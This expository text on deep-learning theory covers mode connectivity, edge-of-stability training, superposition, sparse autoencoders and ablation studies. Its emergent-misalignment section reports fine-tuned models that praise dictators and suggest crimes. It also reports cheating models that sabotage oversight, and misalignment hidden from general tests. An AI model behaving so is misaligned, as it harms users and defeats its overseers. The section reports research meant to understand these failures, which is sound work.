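*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reported that curved paths join networks trained from different random weights, and that the training loss stays nearly constant along these paths. Researchers call this *mode connectivity*, and it is evidence against the intuition that such networks end in separate pits with high loss between them. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found whole multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

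The loss usually rises along a straight line between two solutions, as *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes, but much of this rise comes from differences in how the networks order their units. Suppose one network's first hidden unit responds to horizontal edges and its second to vertical ones, while another network has the same two units in reverse order. The networks compute the same function. Halfway between them, both units are the same blend of the two, so they no longer distinguish horizontal edges from vertical ones. A layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings, so two networks are very unlikely to have the same one by chance.

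Researchers can correct for this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line. Transformer weights can also be changed in other ways, such as by rotation, without changing the function the network computes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for these changes too and found straight paths with little or no rise in loss between separately trained GPT-2 language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extended the result to models with about a billion weights. These paths connect solutions that training found, so they can't rule out bad minima that training doesn't reach.

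### Where the step-size limit comes from

The second expectation has a short proof. Take the loss L(x) = 5x², whose slope is 10x and whose curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 10 everywhere. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

x − η · 10x = (1 − 10η)x.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.19 the factor is −0.9, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time, and after 20 steps 12% of the original distance remains. With η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and after 20 steps the distance is 6.7 times as large as at the start. The boundary between converging and diverging is η = 0.2, which is 2 divided by the curvature.

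With many weights, a quadratic loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature limits the step size. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, gradient descent diverges along the first direction at any step size above 0.1, even though it would converge along the second at any step size below 2. The largest curvature is called the *sharpness*, S, so the rule is η < 2/S. According to textbooks, 1/S is the best choice if nothing else is known about the function.

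Optimisation theory assumes that the curvature doesn't depend on the step size. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, and for other functions theorists usually assume an upper bound on the curvature along the optimiser's path. An engineer can then measure or bound the curvature, choose a step size below the limit it sets, and expect the loss to fall at every step.

### Networks that train at the limit

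Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness during *full-batch* training, in which every step uses the whole training set, to avoid the effects of randomness. In one run they trained a small network on 5,000 photographs with a step size of 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps the loss rose sharply.

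The swings stopped growing, whereas on a quadratic they would have kept growing and ended the run. The sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200, and the loss fell over the long run, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. In another run, they cut the step size to raise the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started to climb again. They found the same behaviour across many kinds of network, including a small transformer trained on text.

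Staying below the limit would have made training much slower. For a standard image network, the sharpness along the path of very small steps rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the step size below the limit throughout would have required a value under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a step size of 0.16. Sharpness rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy datasets, where staying below the limit may be practical.

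### How the swings lower the curvature

Curvature in a network changes with the weights, although the textbook analysis treats it as constant. For example, the toy loss L = ½sx², with weights s and x, has curvature s in the x direction. Its slope with respect to s is ½x², which is positive whenever x is nonzero, so gradient descent then reduces s, and with it the curvature.

With a step size of 0.2, the curvature limit is 10. These are the first steps when we start just above that limit, at s = 10.5 and x = 1.

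| Step | x | Curvature s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 10.28 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 10.14 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 9.98 |
| 5 | −1.28 | 9.81 |

The swings grow while s is above 10, but larger swings push s down faster, and once s falls below 10 the swings shrink. In a real network, something that nobody has yet explained also keeps pushing the curvature up, so the cycle repeats.

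Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this feedback into a theory of where training goes. They averaged the slope over the swings. The part proportional to the swing cancels, because swings to either side offset each other, but the part proportional to its square remains:

average slope ≈ ∇L + ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the average squared swing and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises. Training therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness. At the limit, only one value of σ² makes this penalty exactly cancel the upward push, and inserting it gives a smooth path that they call a *central flow*.

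The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. On a vision transformer, the weights stayed close to the central flow but drifted steadily away from the path predicted by ignoring the swings. The loss always falls along the central flow, so the short rises in the real loss come from the swings around it. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives similar flows for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. The theory still covers only full-batch training, and nobody has proved that the real weights must stay near the flow.

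The predicted limit is also less exact for some other methods. In *The Road Taken* (2026), a network trained with AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, settled at 1.42 times the predicted limit with a step size of 0.01 and 21 times with a step size of 0.1.

### Language models

Developers train language models on random batches, so results from full-batch training might not carry over. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested this at more than 3,000 points in over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each point they replaced the true loss with a quadratic that had the same slope and curvature, then simulated training on it with various step sizes. In one example the simulation stayed stable at the step size the real run used but diverged at 1.2 times that size. Many runs were this close to the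 stability limit, but runs with small batches were not, and others moved away from it when the step size fell far enough late in training.

Before running these simulations, Cai and colleagues had to correct for directions in which the loss curved down, because gradient descent on a quadratic with any such direction diverges at every step size. They found these directions throughout pretraining, although after the opening phase the downward curvature was less than a tenth of the largest upward curvature. The models were therefore never at a local minimum, which fits the argument about saddle points better than the fear of local minima.

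The evidence for larger models is less direct. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, 2026) examined saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They measured how far they could move the weights along the next update before the loss rose. The curvature they inferred from this distance dropped early, then rose for the rest of pretraining. The developers were lowering the step size over the same period, which raises the limit on stable curvature. A model at the edge of stability would show the same rise, but this doesn't establish that OLMo-2 was at the edge.

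### What the limit still predicts, and which habits mislead

The quadratic calculation predicts where the swings begin and in which direction, but not what happens next, because it leaves out the change in curvature. Training can still diverge, and a step that is far too large does damage even when training doesn't diverge. In one set of runs by Cai and colleagues, a step size about ten times the estimated limit led to a worse final loss than moderate steps did. An engineer whose loss shoots up and stays up should still suspect the step size first.

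The most harmful habit to bring from numerical optimisation is to keep measuring the sharpness S and setting the step size to 1/S. When Cohen and colleagues tried this in their 2021 experiments, the loss fell at every step, but the method did clearly worse than a fixed step of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, which often made the loss go up. Each cut in the step size raises the limit on stable sharpness, so the sharpness climbs and the rule cuts the step again. Using a larger step, 2 divided by the curvature along the update, helps only somewhat. Kalra and colleagues cite experiments in which that rule could beat a constant step but not the usual schedule, which raises the step size at first and lowers it later.

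For the same reason, software that rejects any step that increases the loss will rule out the step sizes at which networks train fastest. A rise over a few steps is normal, and the trend over hundreds of steps is a better guide to whether training is working.

A specialist who sees the loss level off may also conclude that training has reached a local minimum and restart from new random weights, but the new run may well reach a similar plateau. It is usually worth training for longer first, or checking whether the loss still curves downward in any direction, because gradient descent can leave a saddle point on its own given enough time.

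## Engineering: separate parts with separate jobs

Suppose a network has trained well but keeps making one kind of mistake. An engineer's instinct is to find the part responsible, repair it and leave the rest alone. That works on cars and well-written software because each part has one job and changing it doesn't disturb the others.

In engineering, parts have separate jobs because designers set the boundaries between them. A car's brakes and radio are separate because someone designed them separately and chose the few connections they share. Programmers do the same with code. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), credit "encapsulation and modular design" with making isolated changes easy. Encapsulation means that the rest of a program can use a component only through a fixed set of commands, so nothing else depends on how the component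 works inside.

In a neural network, nobody decides what each unit in a layer will do, and the usual loss has no term for keeping their jobs separate. If a trained network has separate parts, it is because separation happened to lower the loss.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one *feature*, here meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close, such as units in the early layers of one image network that clearly detect curves. But many others respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

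The proposed explanation is *superposition*. A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the space of activations, spread over several neurons, and the directions overlap a little. A space with n dimensions fits at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it fits grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons.

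### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw. One of them had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five. It computed

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x lists the strengths of the five features, each column of W is one feature's direction in two dimensions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

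When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction. If every direction has length 1, an active feature adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 to the reading of each of the other two. These are the readings before b and ReLU:

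| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, ReLU alone sets both −0.81s to zero, and adding a negative constant removes the 0.31s. With directions of length 1.20 and constants of −0.45, the output is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is correct. A purely linear network can't correct these errors this way, and it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

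*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the case in the second row, where feature 1 reads 1.31 instead of 1, and calls the error tolerable. The error in the third row is much worse, because the highest reading belongs to feature 2, which isn't present.

Such collisions are tolerable if they are rare. Suppose the features occur independently. If each is active on half of all inputs, an active feature coincides with at least one other 94% of the time. This falls to 34% if each is active on 10% of inputs, and to 4% if each is active on 1%. Most properties of text are rarer still, since very few sentences mention any particular person or chemical element. A network that stores rare features in superposition makes occasional errors, but it can use many features it would otherwise have to drop.

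The drawback for the engineer is that no neuron has only one job. If the two numbers in h are the activations of two neurons and feature 1 lies along the first, the five features contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to that neuron's activation. Anyone who adjusts that neuron to correct feature 1 also changes the other four.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the tidy shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model. The assumption that each feature is a single direction is also too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry. In GPT-2, an early language model, the names of the weekdays form a circle.

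### The search for the real parts

If neurons aren't the parts, the feature directions might be. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find them. It takes the activations x from one place in a language model, converts them into a longer list f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The function σ keeps the entries of f from going negative. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the activity in f, and λ sets its strength, so the autoencoder has to rebuild x from only a few active entries. Each entry is called a *latent* and has its own direction, a column of W₂. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it. Many hoped that a large enough dictionary of latents would list the model's actual parts.

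Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this hope with eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding some latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information that those latents captured. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary.

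Larger dictionaries were more complete, but their latents were not always more basic. Leask and colleagues explain why with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give every combination its own, so only one is active at a time. The penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" is made of "blue" and "square". They then trained another autoencoder on the latents' directions and found this kind of compound in GPT-2. A latent for Albert Einstein split into latents for scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E, among others. These breakdowns accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the work covers just two fairly small models. Still, the parts the researchers found depended on the dictionary size they chose, which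 shouldn't happen if they were discovering parts that were already there.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the latents were at least useful for detecting harmful requests, including requests hidden by *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, detected them almost perfectly, even on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About twenty latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team cut back its basic research on the method.

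Sam Marks, another researcher in the field, objected that the experiment couldn't support the team's conclusion, because even a perfect decomposition into concepts might not produce detectors that generalise better than a plain probe. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which offers some support for this reply because it suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later avoided the need for a practical task by testing autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

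Both sides of the exchange think sparse autoencoders can suggest hypotheses. Smith and colleagues used theirs to notice that the harmful and harmless examples in their data differed in formatting, a flaw any detector could have exploited. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), so the advantage of sparse autoencoders may be small.

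### Changing anything changes everything

A small change to a machine learning model can affect the whole model, though an engineer who has given up on naming the parts might still expect the effect to be small and local. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this rule CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input changes, retraining the model may change the weights on all the other inputs. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

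The earlier example with two equal inputs shows this. Gradient descent fitted the output 2 with weights of 1 and 1. If someone deletes the second input and retrains, the first weight becomes 2, although the first input hasn't changed. Now suppose a model uses a temperature reading that is always three degrees too high. Training adapts the weights to the error, so if another team later fixes the thermometer, the predictions get worse.

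The rule comes from experience with live systems rather than a controlled experiment, and "everything" is an exaggeration. The paper recommends ordinary precautions, which still work because they apply outside the model, where people control the boundaries. A team can keep a frozen copy of each input until it has tested the new version, and measure errors separately for different groups of cases so that a gain in one group doesn't hide a loss in another.

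### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a stranger example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

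*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control in which Betley's group fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same vulnerable code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both cases but the apparent intention behind it had changed, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

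A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. By this measure, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads, because the eight questions were a selection. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates also change substantially when different judges or thresholds are applied to the same answers.

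*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication had found the result highly unexpected.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that emergent misalignment wasn't limited to training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

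The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it can't just be the loss of safety training. It appeared again when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. But when models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, without the broad malice. Human-written training data had the broad effect only if the fine-tuned model was already slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

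### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why fine-tuning a language model on insecure code also changes its behaviour on other topics. In the first, the training data is evidence about who is speaking. A language model already represents the kind of person who wrote a text, because this helps to predict the next word, and a person who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. Fine-tuning shifts the representation towards that kind of person, which affects every topic. In the second, the weight changes that improve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

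Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, Wang and colleagues found evidence for a shared representation. They looked for latents that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, then tested which of them changed the model's behaviour. They named the most effective one "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of a misaligned model suppressed them. This is probably the best evidence so far that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models. By steering one feature, they raised the misalignment of normal models to as much as 62%.

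Nadaf looked for the representation before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations reflected how the speaker was described. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay in largely the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. When he removed these persona directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect, and adding the persona directions to the model before fine-tuning raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

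The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so it wasn't the targeted repair an engineer would want. All of this comes from one model and one independent researcher. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the well-known control result in his model's written answers. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for copies trained on the educational version. He did find a small difference in the expected direction when he measured how the first training step affected the probability of misaligned answers.

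Other evidence doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Vetter and colleagues traced the persona features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. It may matter that the model practises giving bad answers itself, rather than just learning to continue a story about someone bad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is uneven, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help to predict how badly it will answer afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises such explanations for relying on complicated manipulations of internal representations that researchers define subjectively. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

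A programmer may find the persona explanation less strange than the experiment. Many programs use the same library, and a change to the library affects all of them. If the model has something like a shared component for the kind of speaker it is imitating, the engineer was wrong to assume that different parts of the model handle different topics, such as programming and politics.

Isolated changes are possible, but someone has to train for them. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes fine-tuning with an added penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. A follow-up by the same group, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model is misaligned in other fields too, and found the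 general one more stable and more efficient. Without the penalty, training therefore tends towards the general solution.

Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which later harmless fine-tuning hid the problem from general tests and left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. This is one of several ways a fixed failure can return. An engineer who fine-tunes a model should test it on subjects far from the training data, and test any repair on prompts very close to that data.

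### Swapped layers, stitched networks and added weights

Pope's examples of swapped layers, stitched networks and added weight changes each work for a different reason. They seem to contradict the points above because they make networks look more modular than any car.

The effect of swapping layers in a transformer depends on how it combines them. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. Applying layer f and then layer g to a list h gives h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)), while the opposite order gives h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). If both outputs are small compared with h, both results are close to h + f(h) + g(h). For example, if h is the single number 10, with f(h) = 0.01h² and g(h) = 0.1h, the original order gives 12.10 and the swapped order gives 12.21. If both functions are a hundred times stronger, the original order gives 1,210 and the swapped order gives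 12,210, about ten times as much.

Designers did impose an interface by having every layer read from and add to the same list, but they didn't assign the layers separate jobs. If a network tolerates having neighbouring layers swapped, that is evidence that their jobs aren't sharply different, not that the network is modular in the engineering sense.

*Model stitching* joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Leask and colleagues recount that researchers proposed it in 2015 and 2021 to measure how similarly two networks represent their inputs. It normally needs a transformation at the join, because separately trained networks order their units differently. Pope's claim that stitching needs no retraining rests on a method that describes every input by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples, which gives both networks the same coordinates. The later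 layers must still be trained to use that description. Stitching shows that networks trained on similar data arrive at similar representations, but not that the pieces inside each half are independent.

Adding weight changes is arguably the closest neural networks come to real modularity. If θ₀ is a pretrained model's weights and θ_A the weights after fine-tuning on task A, the difference θ_A − θ₀ is called a *task vector*. Adding the task vectors for A and B to θ₀ works if the change for B hardly affects the model's answers on A. High dimensions help, as they do in superposition, because two random directions among a million weights typically have an overlap of about 0.001, so two unrelated changes will barely interfere.

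Harmful fine-tuning changes are related, however. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a finding that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction in their activations. Nadaf measured an overlap of 0.90 between separately trained misaligned models, where chance would give 0.11, and found that training on one subject shifted the model's preference for misaligned answers on another. He also divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects. Training on the mixture caused more broad misalignment than the sum of the separate weight changes and the greater variety of the data could explain. Adding weight changes is reasonable to try, but the resulting model needs the same broad tests as any other fine-tuned model.

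When a part is removed, a modular system loses one ability and keeps the rest, while a redundant system loses little of anything. Swapping neighbouring layers can't distinguish modularity from redundancy, because both layers are still present afterwards. Switching a part off is a more direct test, but even that result is hard to interpret because networks can partly compensate for the loss.

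## Neuroscience: locating a function by removing a part

Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about brain regions from people who had lost them to strokes or injuries. If damage to one region regularly takes away one ability, that region probably matters for the ability. This reasoning has worked well for language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can have severe trouble with language but still do arithmetic, reason and understand what others are thinking (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024, *The LLM Language Network*).

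Researchers call the same experiment on a network *ablation*. They replace the activations of some part with zeros, average values or values from another input, and see how the output changes. Unlike a stroke, ablation lets them remove exactly the part they choose, repeat the test on the same input and then put the part back. A neuroscientist is therefore likely to expect ablation to show even more clearly what each part does.

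### From damage to function

When damage to a part takes away one ability and spares another, the part may still serve both. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more strain on it. Psychologists call this pattern, in which one ability suffers much more than another, a *single dissociation*. They put more trust in a *double dissociation*, where a second patient has the opposite pattern, because a difference in strain can't explain both patterns.

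Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a well-known pair of patients. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The traditional conclusion is that the two kinds of word depend on separate parts of the brain, or *modules*.

Some apparent double dissociations come from damage to a single system. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource. A patient with 70% of it left scores 90 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a patient with 30% left scores 10 and 30. Each patient is better at a different task, but the second patient did worse on both, so a difference in severity alone could explain the scores. It can't explain CAV and PW, because each of them read one kind of word better than the other patient did.

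The argument assumes that damage removes one part and leaves the others working as before, and that abilities which can fail separately depend on separate parts.

### A double dissociation without modules

David Plaut tested the second assumption in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) by damaging a network that had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The network turned a word's letters into a pattern over 98 units that stood for features of meaning, then turned that pattern into sounds. A loop of "clean-up" units moved the rough initial pattern closer to the meaning of a known word. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones.

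Cutting connections from the letters mostly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired its reading of concrete words. The network used both pathways for both kinds of word, though anyone who saw only these results would infer a separate module for each kind. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that words with more features made better use of the clean-up loop, so they depended less on the connections from the letters.

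Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the two damaged places could count as modules, depending on the definition. He and Nick Chater had argued that damage to a network without modules produces only single dissociations, provided the network spreads its processing over enough units. In a small network, losing one unit can shift the results in either direction. Thirty hidden units were too few in one of Bullinaria's examples, and Plaut's hidden layers had ten each. But Bullinaria later obtained a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones in a network that did spread its processing widely.

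Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network that linked letters directly to meanings, with no hidden layer. They trained it ten times from different random weights, made ten copies of each result, and cut 10 to 80% of the connections in each copy at random, giving them 100 simulated patients. When they cut connections between letters and meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones, so damage to the same set of connections produced opposite deficits.

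Their standard was loose, since they counted small imbalances as well as large ones, and the network knew only 80 words. Still, *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a similar result as the two tails of a bell curve. This is a real danger with patients, because the best-known cases are the most extreme. Chater concluded that double dissociation isn't a reliable general rule for discovering how a mind is organised, although a patient's results can still count against a particular theory.

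### A microprocessor with its transistors removed

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the chip in an early Atari games console. Unlike Plaut's network, the chip has modules, and engineers fully understand it. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games when removed.

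The logic of lesion studies implies that a transistor is a *Donkey Kong* transistor if removing it breaks only that game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, and one game may depend on a step that another doesn't use. The pattern would probably not hold for a fourth game.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that the experiment might have revealed more if the researchers could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because a game uses many at once. People who study language models can come closer to isolating one operation by comparing two inputs that differ in only one word or number.

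### When another part takes over

Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two units' values, both equal to 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so each seems to contribute nothing, but removing both reduces it to 0. If the output is instead the smaller of the two values, removing either unit reduces it to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole output.

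Removing pairs of units would expose both cases, but there are too many pairs to try. AlKhamissi and colleagues count 131,072 units in one language model with 8 billion weights, which makes about 8.6 billion pairs. A backup may also involve more than two units.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much a language model compensates when a layer is removed. They had a model with 7 billion weights complete 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. A transformer's layers all add to one running list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate how much an attention layer directly raised the score of the model's answer. If nothing else in the model changed, removing that layer would lower the score by the same amount.

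When a layer was removed, the score usually fell by much less than that layer had contributed. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that had contributed 2 points would seem to contribute only 0.6.

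The cause remains unknown. One suspect was *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units and might teach a network to keep backups, but the developers trained this model without it. The network compensates within a single calculation, while its weights stay fixed. The usual name for the effect, *self-repair*, can therefore mislead, because it suggests something like a patient's recovery after a stroke, in which the brain reorganises itself.

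Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after removing single attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

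Possibly 30% of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides its list of numbers by the list's size. Suppose the list is (4, 3), where the first number favours the right answer. Its size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. If a head supplied 2 of the 4, removing it would lower the score by 2/5 = 0.4 if the size stayed at 5. But the new list, (2, 3), has a size of only 3.6, so the score falls by only 0.25, to 0.55, even though no other part has taken over the head's job.

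### Neurons that respond to one class

Neuroscientists have long been interested in cells that respond to one kind of thing, and a neuron in an image network that responds only to cats looks like an obvious place to find the network's knowledge of cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

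(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

They then removed neurons one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from losing it was 0.095, close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. A "unit" in these networks was a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. One possible reason for such results is superposition, since a network can spread a feature over many neurons.

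Removing a single unit can also mislead because other units may take over its function. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that when other researchers removed several units together, selectivity appeared to be beneficial after all. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks didn't need selective neurons and were sometimes worse for having them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later reported that selectivity is important in the first passes through the training data. Removing neurons from a fully trained network can't reveal that they were useful earlier in training.

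Morcos and colleagues learned more from ablation about whole networks than about individual neurons. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than others as the researchers removed more units. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with various settings, robustness to removal had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. This use of ablation doesn't require assigning a function to each neuron.

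### Finding a fact and changing it

A language model may have learned a fact that is wrong or out of date. If a researcher could find the layer that holds the fact, that layer would seem the natural place to correct it.

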